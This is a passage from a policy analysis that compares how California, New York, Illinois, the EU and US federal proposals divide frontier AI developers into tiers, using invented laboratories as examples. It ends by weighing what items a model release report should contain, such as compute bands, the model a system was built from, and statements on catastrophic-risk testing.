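Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu examined these rules in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024). They looked for "bunching", an unusually large number of companies just below a threshold. If companies did not mind the rules, the number of companies should change smoothly as float increases. If a smooth curve predicts 100 companies just below the threshold but there are 130, about 30 of them are probably holding their float down. The value they give up to do so indicates how much they would pay to avoid the rules.

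Ewens, Xiao and Xu found significant bunching at several thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012, which shows that companies respond to scaled disclosure. From this bunching, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed US company about 4% of its market value. They also found that regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

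The 4% figure should not be applied to SB 53 because it covers financial reporting and corporate governance, which involve different work from testing a model. The incentives differ too. A listed company can reduce its public float without losing customers, by buying back shares or leaving more of them with insiders. A laboratory usually has to sell less to reduce its revenue. If crossing the revenue threshold costs $10 million a year, a laboratory with $490 million in revenue would still gain from an extra $50 million in sales if the profit on them exceeded that cost.

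Fast growth further weakens the incentive to stay below $500 million. A laboratory whose revenue triples every year goes from an annual rate of $450 million to $500 million in about five weeks. To stay below the threshold for long, it would have to slow down sharply while its competitors kept growing. There are also too few frontier developers for researchers to detect bunching. The securities study could look for a pattern across many companies, but three laboratories with revenue of $480 million could easily be a coincidence.

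Some forms of avoidance cost less than turning customers away. A laboratory could sell its model through a partner and receive only a share of the sales. If customers paid the partner $900 million and the partner passed on $400 million, the laboratory might report only the $400 million and stay in the lower tier, provided neither company controlled the other. The laboratory could also move a January release up to December to avoid adding risk summaries to its report.

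The compute threshold is easier to avoid because a developer chooses how much compute to use. A rich company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5% and escape both the framework and the release report. Tamarack would have less reason to do the same, since crossing the threshold would bring little more than a 60-word report and a duty to report incidents. This is an advantage of the lighter tier over a single set of heavy duties, because small developers have little reason to limit a training run to stay outside the law. Companies at the frontier also have limited reason to stay under the threshold. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and a company that stopped at a fifth of that would give up a large amount of compute that its competitors could still use.

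## Other ways of dividing the duties

New York and Illinois have closely copied California's two tiers, while the European Union and some proposals in Washington divide developers differently. These approaches differ in what puts a developer in the heavier tier, what a developer in the lighter tier must do, and who checks compliance.

Every one of these designs puts Google in the heavier tier, so the first two questions barely matter for it. They matter a great deal for Hornbeam, an invented laboratory with 200 employees. Hornbeam has spent $3 billion on AI research in each of the last three years. It has never sold anything, and all the money came from investors, none of whom controls the company. It has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and offers it to the public as a free chatbot. Under SB 53, Hornbeam is a smaller frontier developer, so it must publish a release report with the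 seven basic items but does not have to disclose anything its own tests found.

### New York's register of large developers

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated rewrite of it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

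New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute. The amended version replaced that test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This change in definition moves a laboratory with huge computing bills and no sales into the tier with lighter duties.

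Developers below the revenue line must still publish a release report. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places that duty on "a frontier developer" and lists the same seven items as California's law. Only a large frontier developer must add the four summaries about catastrophic risk. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine read it the same way in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hornbeam could therefore satisfy both states by posting one document. As in California, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties only from large developers.

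New York's main addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its significant owners, meaning anyone with 5% or more of a private company, or 50% or more of a publicly traded one
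- three people whom officials can contact

A private company must also name those who held 5% or more at any time in the past five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or the model changes owners. It also pays a share of the office's running costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Over a full year that is $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company in the tier.

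New York's office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has nothing like it, and the list will settle some doubts about who is in the upper tier, though outsiders can already name most of those companies. Nobody can count the companies in the lower tier, and New York does not ask them to register. A form with a name, an address and a contact would take Hornbeam almost no effort, and the state would know that the laboratory exists before it releases a model.

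Some smaller changes make New York's law a little stricter than California's. Every frontier developer, including Hornbeam, has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, where California asks how it "approaches" them. It also needs the office's agreement to send its summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than every three months. The office can also make rules and consider additional publication requirements. That power might let officials add a question about safety testing to the basic release report without new legislation, though a developer could well challenge a rule that went far beyond the seven items in the statute. However, New York's law has no protections for whistleblowers.

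### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same seven items for every frontier developer. Large developers must write a framework, register every year and summarise their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit, as lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

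Published accounts disagree about when all this begins. According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports Greenberg Traurig:

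| Duty in Illinois | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Release reports, from all frontier developers | 1 January 2027, because the provision has no date of its own and the Act takes effect then |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, from all frontier developers | 1 January 2027, for the same reason |
| Registration of large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety frameworks of large developers | 1 January 2028 |
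| Yearly audits of large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later |

In 2027, a large developer's release report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. Companies that already have a framework for California can use that one, so the gap probably won't matter much.

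Each year the developer hires a third-party auditor with demonstrated competence and access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, though the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no notes.

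The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosure. The report must describe any material departures and recommend improvements, assess the company's internal controls, and explain how the auditor did the work. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

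Auditing fills a gap in California's scheme. Suppose a release report states that outside biologists spent six weeks testing a model, but they spent only three days and warned that they had not finished. A reader in California has no way to find out. An Illinois auditor could ask for the biologists' contract and emails. An auditor could also look into disputes like the one over whether OpenAI followed its own policy on GPT-5.3-Codex.

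The auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, but the company decides what to promise. If a framework calls for three automated tests and a meeting, the auditor confirms that they took place. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether three tests were enough or whether the model is safe to release. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

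None of this applies to Hornbeam, which has no revenue and so needs no audit, framework or registration. Illinois still requires it to produce the basic release report, report serious incidents promptly, protect staff who raise the alarm, and be honest in anything it says about catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois supervise large developers differently, but they use the same threshold to separate large developers from small ones.

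### Europe sorts the models

The European Union's AI Act sorts developers of general-purpose models by what their models can do, not by revenue. It uses training compute as the first indicator of capability.

The lighter duties, in Article 53, fall on anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, with no requirement that the model be near the frontier. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest 10^23 operations as a rough starting point, a thousandth of the American threshold. A provider, the Act's word for the company responsible for a model, has four tasks:

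- write technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results among other things, and give it to regulators on request
- give other companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The heavier duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against theft and intrusion.

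That line is ten times lower than California's. By Epoch AI's estimate, a new model the size of Mistral Large 2 would face the heavier duties in Europe but none in California. A provider above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line based on other evidence, such as its test scores or the number of businesses that use it. The American states have no equivalent power over small but dangerous models.

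Hornbeam falls in the heavier tier because training its model took 50 times the compute of the European threshold. The Act applies even though the model is free. The laboratory would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it would. Having no sales would not protect it from a fine for ignoring its duties, because the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

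A model that Hornbeam used only internally would probably fall outside the Act. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude models used purely for a company's internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Europe therefore has largely the same gap as the American release reports, although its gap comes from a rule about reaching the market rather than one about money.

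#### Small firms and open models

Small companies are not exempt from the duties, but they get help meeting them. The recitals call for simpler ways for them to comply without excessive costs. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which allows small companies to seek support from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Oddly, Hornbeam might qualify for this help. The EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise requires fewer than 250 staff, and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A laboratory with 200 staff and no turnover meets that definition, unless it has to add a large investor's figures to its own. In Europe this does the public little harm, because the company still has to assess its model.

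Providers of open-source models are exempt from writing the documentation for regulators and for other companies. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk.

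When Tamarack AI, the invented company with $40 million in revenue, posts its model's weights, California requires 60 words of disclosure. In Europe, the same release would trigger every duty in Articles 53 and 55, because the model is well over the systemic-risk threshold and so loses the exemption for open licenses.

Europe's rules are also clearer about companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A software company that adds one thirty-thousandth of the original compute is far below that threshold, but California's law doesn't make clear whether the same company would count as the modified model's developer.

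#### What the European public can read

Most of the information that Article 53 requires never reaches the public. Regulators see the technical documentation if they ask, other companies see the part meant for them, and the Act protects confidential information. Of the four basic duties, only the training summary requires publication. A novelist can learn from it whether her publisher's website was a likely source, but not whether anyone tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

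Providers of the riskiest models send the AI Office much more. Under the code of practice, this includes a safety framework and a report on each model. Signatories agree to publish summaries of these documents where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. That condition gives them a lot of discretion over whether to publish, while California requires large developers to do so.

The European approach is defensible because officials with technical staff can ask follow-up questions, and a company can tell them in confidence how someone got around its safeguards. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, which no American state does under these laws. But the approach depends on the office having the staff and the will to use what it receives, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. A published report lets a rival laboratory or a graduate student spot an error that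 an overworked official has missed.

### Congress: from revenue to revenue and spending

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), invited comments before the bill's formal introduction.

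The draft kept the $500 million revenue line. Large developers would publish and follow a framework, and every frontier developer would publish a report when it deployed a new model. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes risk assessments and mitigation steps in that report and doesn't limit them to large developers. If the wording is exact, Hornbeam would have to disclose far more than any of the three states requires. But the summary may be imprecise, since summaries of SB 53 have mistakenly merged the two lists. It also mentions fines of up to $1 million a day, again without limiting them to large developers.

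The draft's checking system went further than Illinois's, which requires only an audit of whether a developer followed its framework. Under the draft, a large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, to do that audit and also assess whether the framework was good enough.

In exchange, the draft would have overridden state and local laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. It would have left in place laws on the use of AI, generally applicable laws and ordinary rights to sue, and the override would have expired after three years. Lawyers at DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

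#### The FRONTIER Act

The draft's writers split it into separate bills because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) abandoned the $500 million threshold. Under the text released in July, a frontier developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A third tier, for "very large" developers, requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company classifies them in its accounts.

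The calculation is repeated on the first day of each month. This fixes a weakness in California's test, which leaves a fast-growing laboratory in the lighter tier until January. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a laboratory would be classed as large within weeks of passing both thresholds. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, provided the bill had been law for at least a year.

Hornbeam would still fall in the lighter tier. Its spending of $9 billion over three years is nine times the threshold for a large developer, but the bill also sets a revenue threshold, and Hornbeam has no revenue. A laboratory could spend $100 billion and remain in the lighter tier as long as it sold almost nothing. In practice such a company might not stay there long, because the revenue threshold of $50 million over three years is about one good corporate contract. The bill thus narrows the gap only for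 laboratories that have some customers.

The duties have three levels. All companies that train frontier models would publish information about them, according to Saxena. The lawmakers' own summary, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), includes model cards among the requirements that vary with a developer's size. Large developers would also need a framework and a yearly compliance audit by an outsider. For very large developers, a licensed organization would judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

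The June draft would have required licensed organizations to answer the same question for every large developer, but none of the three state laws requires anyone to answer it. The question is hard because the benefits of a model are spread over millions of users, while the risk may be a small chance of a disaster that has never happened. Two competent assessors could disagree by a factor of a hundred about that chance. But the bill gives them a reason to be careful, because an organization can lose its license if models it approved fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

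The bill also improves on California's undefined phrase "substantially modified". It covers a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Connecting an old model to new tools could qualify even if its weights stayed the same. Less helpfully, officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so they could not use regulation to cover smaller training runs if those began to produce dangerous models.

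#### Where the bill stands

Congress had enacted neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

The bill as introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal requirements a minimum, so more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text was not yet public at the end of November.

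The difference could decide which framework rules apply to a mid-sized company. Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue last year but spends only $250 million a year on AI. California treats it as large, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because its spending over 36 months comes to $750 million. If federal law replaced California's, the company could lose its duty to have a framework. If federal law only set a floor, California could keep requiring one.

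The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and what they will do about AI is still unclear, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill of his own that would require published safety protocols. At a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he objected to a three-year override, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. That argument is weak for the basic release report, since the three states ask for the same seven items. It is stronger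 for audits and registration, but those aren't required of smaller developers.

### Counting what a company spends

Two proposals from the summer of 2025 would have put Hornbeam in the heavier tier. One was the transparency framework that Anthropic published in July in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It suggested, as examples for discussion, that the rules might apply to frontier developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending (spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centers).

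Hornbeam fails the revenue test, but it spends at least three times the spending threshold, and a developer has to meet only one of the two tests. It would therefore have to publish a safety framework, and a system card for each model summarising its tests, their results and the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar spending figure, over three years instead of one, but has the opposite result for Hornbeam because a developer must meet both tests.

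If Congress made either test sufficient, any frontier developer with $50 million in sales over three years would count as large, and Tamarack might well be one of them. To cover Hornbeam but not Tamarack, Congress would also have to raise the revenue figure.

Anthropic's plan has a different weakness, because it would place no duties on companies below both thresholds. Tamarack, which is below both, could release a frontier model without publishing even the model's name and release date. California later improved on this by adding a basic report for everyone. The two ideas are easy to combine, with a spending test used to select the companies in the upper tier and a basic report required from the rest.

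Anthropic's plan relied mainly on public disclosure to check compliance. Outsiders would compare a company's actions with its promises, and the law would prohibit lying about compliance, which would also give whistleblowers a violation to report. The plan did not require a yearly audit.

#### The case for regulating companies

Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argued that the law's basic unit should be the company rather than the model. One trigger they considered was yearly spending on AI research and development above a threshold such as $1 billion.

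They first point to the familiar weaknesses of training compute as a measure, including its poor fit with reasoning models and distillation. A law that applies only once a single model passes a fixed compute threshold may miss the company making the most progress.

They also pointed out that many of the worst risks are not tied to any single released model. Thieves may steal a model's weights before its launch. Staff may use an unreleased system to speed up their own research, or give it more access than they should. Good security and sound internal decisions protect against these dangers across the company. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole instead of approving each loan.

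Suppose Hornbeam withdrew its chatbot and used its next three models only in its own laboratory. It would never have to publish a release report for them, and European law would probably not apply either. A rule triggered by $3 billion in yearly spending would still cover the company, and could require a framework for security and internal use before there was anything to release.

A company that spends less than $1 billion may still build the most dangerous model. A $1 billion trigger would not cover Tamarack whatever its model can do, just as California's revenue threshold does not. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not present company-level rules as a complete replacement for rules about models and their uses, and the case for company-level rules is much stronger if the two work together. A spending trigger alone would also cover too many companies. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on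 self-driving software without training a general-purpose model, so the law would still need some test of what kind of AI a company builds.

Spending is harder for outsiders to measure than revenue. A private laboratory's chip rentals do not appear in any public filing, and a company near the spending threshold could argue that half its engineers work on products, not research. The FRONTIER Act's long definition of AI spending shows that lawmakers expect such arguments. Still, any company that spends $3 billion a year keeps accounts for its investors, and an official with the power to request them could quickly determine which side of the threshold Hornbeam is on.

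### The designs compared

| Design | What puts a developer in the heavier tier | What the lighter tier owes | Who checks | Hornbeam: no revenue, $3 billion a year in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | A frontier model, and revenue above $500 million last year | Release report with seven items; incident reports | State officials; no audit; fines for large developers only | Lighter tier |
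| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same seven items; incident reports within 72 hours | An office that registers large developers and can make rules; no audit; fines for large developers only | Lighter tier, with no registration |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028) | Same as California | Same seven items; incident reports within 72 hours | State officials, and a yearly outside audit of large developers; fines for large developers only | Lighter tier, with no audit |
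| EU AI Act (in force for these models) | A model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Documents for regulators and customers, a copyright policy and a public training summary; less for open models | The AI Office, which can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines | Heavier tier, if it offers the model in Europe |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | A frontier model, and revenue above $500 million | A release report, which may include risk assessments | Licensed outside organizations, for large developers | Lighter tier |
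| FRONTIER Act (as introduced, July 2026) | A frontier model, and over 36 months both revenue above $50 million and $1 billion or more of AI spending | Published information about its models | Outside auditors for large developers; licensed assessors for very large ones | Lighter tier, until its sales over 36 months pass $50 million |
| Anthropic's proposal (July 2025) | A frontier model, and about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending a year | Nothing | The public, backed by a ban on lying about compliance | Heavier tier |
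| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal (2025) | The company's own characteristics, such as $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Nothing under the company-level rules | Left open | Heavier tier, even if it releases nothing |

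## What a release report should contain

A reader can learn from SB 53's seven items who made a model and roughly what it is for. Any addition should help someone make a decision, so it makes sense to start with the people who would read a fuller report.

### Who would use the facts

A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' records would want to know what the model does badly and whether its medical knowledge stops in 2024.

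An outside researcher who has tricked a model into explaining how to grow a pathogen needs a contact address that somebody reads. She also needs to know which other models came from the same original because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a trick that defeats one model's safeguards can often defeat those of many others.

An official at California's Office of Emergency Services might hear that criminals are using a model to break into water companies. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the official should call the developer and ask it to cut the criminals off. If anyone can download the weights, calling the developer won't stop the attack, and the official should warn the water companies first.

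The basic report produces hardly any evidence about AI risks for later policy, although Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to produce it. A legislator deciding whether $500 million is the right revenue threshold, for example, would want to know how many developers are below it, how big their models are and whether anyone tests them.

Some of these people could get the facts from a confidential filing. Bommasani and colleagues prefer public disclosure in many cases, because governments have limited resources and because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm.

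### How to judge an item

Besides being useful, each item in a release report should be easy to provide, which usually means that the company already has the information. Outsiders should have some way to detect false information, and publishing the item should not reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest a sensible rule for what to keep secret. A company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. It can describe a risk in general terms without harm, but should withhold the details of a specific flaw until the people who can fix it have had notice.

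The wording of an item matters as much as its subject. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. To prevent companies from satisfying the standard with empty prose, it favors specific questions, such as whether a report describes the experience of the people who wrote the test questions, over vague ones, such as whether it describes how the test was developed. Most of SB 53's seven items are not this specific, so "general assistance" can pass as a description of intended uses.

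### What existing lists would add

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, when a typical model did one narrow job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. They wanted developers to report how well a model performed, broken down by groups of people where relevant, and which uses it was unsuitable for. McCaslin and colleagues call it the most widely adopted format of its kind. Compared with SB 53's list, the model card mainly adds performance results. It was not designed to address the risk that a general-purpose model might help someone make a weapon.

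The longest list is the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Beside each field are boxes showing whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Its additions to the seven items include:

- the model's exact name and versions, and evidence that a copy is authentic
- any earlier model that the provider modified or fine-tuned
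- the model's architecture, its size and the inputs it accepts
- how people can get access to it, and under what license
- how the provider trained it and where the data came from
- the compute and energy used in training

The form has some good ideas for limiting secrecy and cost. For example, the AI Office sees the number of parameters to two significant figures, while other companies see only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. But a form completed at the recommended length would run to about 3,000 words, and the public would see it only if the provider chose to publish it. The form also has no field for dangerous-capability tests, which the Code covers in a separate chapter for models with systemic risk.

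California already has a separate training data law, AB 2013, which covers generative AI that developers of any size make publicly available to Californians, so a smaller frontier developer will often have to comply with both laws. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Three cover origin: the sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it was collected. Six cover content: the number of data points, their types, any copyright, trademark or patent protection, personal information, aggregate consumer information, and the use of synthetic (computer-generated) data. The other three cover any cleaning or processing, the date the developer first used each dataset, and how the data serves the system's purpose.

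AB 2013 shows that a long list of required disclosures can yield little information if the items are loosely worded. Lawyers at Ervin Cohen & Jessup ask whether a developer could satisfy the first item by listing its sources without saying which company supplied which dataset. If so, a developer that bought its data through a broker might disclose very little. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* adds that the law has no compliance mechanism and does not mention trade secrets.

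Data disclosures mostly help people with questions about copyright and privacy. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* similarly describes Europe's public summary as a way to help rightsholders and others enforce their rights. A basic release report could link to the AB 2013 page without discussing training data further.

Bommasani and colleagues name five areas where the industry discloses too little: how companies acquire data, their safety practices, their security practices, the tests they run before release, and the effects of their models after release. A release report cannot cover the last area, because a model has had no effects yet on the day it is released. They suggest getting that information later from the companies that host models, which can count downloads or users. A full account of safety and security practices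 would be close to a safety framework. Of the five areas, testing best fits a short report.

STREAM has 28 criteria, which apply only to chemistry and biology benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). They range from the number of questions in a test to any disagreements about what the results mean. That would be far too much detail for a basic report, but some of the criteria are useful for a shorter safety statement.

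### Seven candidates

These are the main candidates for a fuller basic report:

| Candidate | Main use | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders check it? | Harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band for training compute | Working out which duties the developer has | Minutes, since it needs the total to know whether the Act applies | Roughly | Small; it hints at the training budget |
| Model it was built from | Tracing a flaw that several models share | Minutes | Often, if the weights are public; seldom otherwise | Usually small, though it could expose a private licensing deal |
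| Whether the weights are downloadable | Choosing a response to misuse | Seconds | Yes, at once | None |
| Knowledge cutoff | Choosing a model for work that depends on recent facts | Minutes | Roughly, by asking the model about dated events | Very little |
| Known limits | Avoiding unsuitable uses | Days, for a serious answer | Only by testing the model | Small, unless it describes a flaw that attackers can use |
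| Contact for reporting vulnerabilities | Warning the developer | Staff time for as long as people use the model | Yes, by writing to it | None |
| Statement on catastrophic-risk tests | Deciding whether to use, test or restrict the model | About an hour, if it doesn't require new tests | Partly, if an outside tester confirms it | Small, if it leaves out dangerous details |

### A compute band and the developer's tier

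A company could report the total compute used to train its model as one of four bands: below 10^26 operations, 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, 3 × 10^26 to 10^27, or above 10^27.

Under the European form, the AI Office similarly receives a figure with at least two significant digits, while national authorities receive only the order of magnitude. Rounding to an order of magnitude would not work well in California, because a developer could round 9.6 × 10^25 up to 10^26 and readers could not tell whether the model was above the legal threshold. The bands therefore need a boundary exactly at the threshold.

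Suppose a listed company with $2 billion in revenue publishes a report containing only the seven basic items. Today a reader cannot tell whether it has broken the law. If its model took more than 10^26 operations, the company must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, but below that threshold even the basic report is voluntary. If the report included a compute band, the reader could tell which rules applied by looking up the previous year's revenue in the company's accounts. A private company's revenue might be available only from press reports, so it would help if the report also stated which tier the company thinks it is in.

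If a company gave a false band, outsiders would have some chance of noticing. Tamarack 2, the invented model from the earlier example, took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Tamarack posts the weights, so anyone can work out the number of active parameters. Under AB 2013 the company must also publish the amount of training data, though it may give a range. If the model has 800 billion active parameters and the company reports 30 to 50 trillion tokens, the formula C = 6 × N × D gives between 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26 operations. That fits the second band and rules out the first, although the formula leaves out reinforcement learning. If the company says only "more than a trillion tokens", outsiders can't check the band this way.

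For a model whose weights are private, outsiders would have only rough estimates of training compute, like Epoch AI's, so a mismatch of one band would prove little. A company that claimed to be under 10^26 when estimates put it at 6 × 10^26 would need to explain the difference. Disclosing a band would also do limited harm, because when its upper limit is three times its lower limit, competitors learn little that they could not have estimated.

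The report should also separate the compute the developer used itself from the compute used to train the model it built on. A bank that fine-tuned a downloaded model might report a total of 3 × 10^26 operations, of which it used 10^22 itself. SB 53 leaves it unclear whether that bank is a frontier developer. If developers published both figures, the Department of Technology could at least see how many companies this ambiguity affects, though the legal question would remain.

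This check has two weaknesses. It cannot identify developers that publish no report, because they disclose no compute band. And a false compute figure might not violate SB 53's rule against misleading statements, so a law that required the figure should also prohibit lying about it.

### The model's origins and its weights

The European form includes the name and version of any earlier model that the provider modified. Suppose ten companies build products on Tamarack 2, and a researcher then finds a string of text that switches off its refusals. If all ten had named Tamarack 2 in their reports, an official could draw up, in an afternoon, a list of products to check. Without those reports, the official would have to ask every company that might have used the model.

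A model can inherit from another by training on its outputs as well as through fine-tuning. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. The European form includes a question about the models that generated synthetic data, but only regulators see the answer. A basic report could name any model that supplied a substantial share of the training data. Smaller shares should be exempt because the web is full of text written by chatbots, and no developer can trace all of it. Companies that trained on a competitor's outputs without permission would have a reason not to name the model, so this part of the answer would be the least reliable.

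Developers should also report whether a model's weights can be downloaded. McCaslin and colleagues consider evidence about a model's dangers especially important for models with downloadable weights. Developers can answer in one word without revealing anything confidential.

Developers of downloadable models could also include a fingerprint of the model file, as the European form suggests. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Researchers could use it to confirm that they are examining the model the developer released.

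### Knowledge cutoff and known limits

A knowledge cutoff is the date of the most recent material that a model learned from in training. A lawyer would want to know whether a model's cutoff falls before a major change in the law. The nearest equivalent in AB 2013 is the period when a developer collected its data, but a developer can collect a library of 1990s books in 2025. The cutoff is almost no help in assessing catastrophic risk, and customers can get it from the developer or estimate it themselves, so it is reasonable to leave it voluntary.

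Statements of known limits would be very useful if developers wrote them honestly and in detail, but they would probably say only that the model may make mistakes, which is true of every model. The European form asks more specifically about the kinds of systems a company can build the model into. But it lets the provider describe either suitable or unsuitable systems, so the provider never has to name an unsuitable use. Asking only for unsuitable uses would help a little, but a lawyer could still write "any use where errors could cause harm", and it would probably take several pages of wording to prevent such answers. A hospital can get a better answer by asking its own questions before it signs a contract.

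### An address for reporting flaws

A general enquiries form satisfies SB 53, but a researcher who finds a way to bypass a model's safeguards should not have to report it to the inbox that receives billing complaints. A separate address would cost little to set up, though someone would have to read the messages, which could take a few hours a week at a company with 60 employees.

Researchers also need to know whether they are allowed to look for flaws. Bommasani and colleagues write that terms of service often prohibit safety research, so people who find a problem risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Requiring such a promise would go beyond disclosure, but a release report could at least make public whether the developer permits this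 research.

### A safety statement without a framework

The most valuable addition would be a plain statement of whether anyone tested the model for catastrophic risks. It could follow the Act's definition and have one entry for each kind of danger:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks or serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
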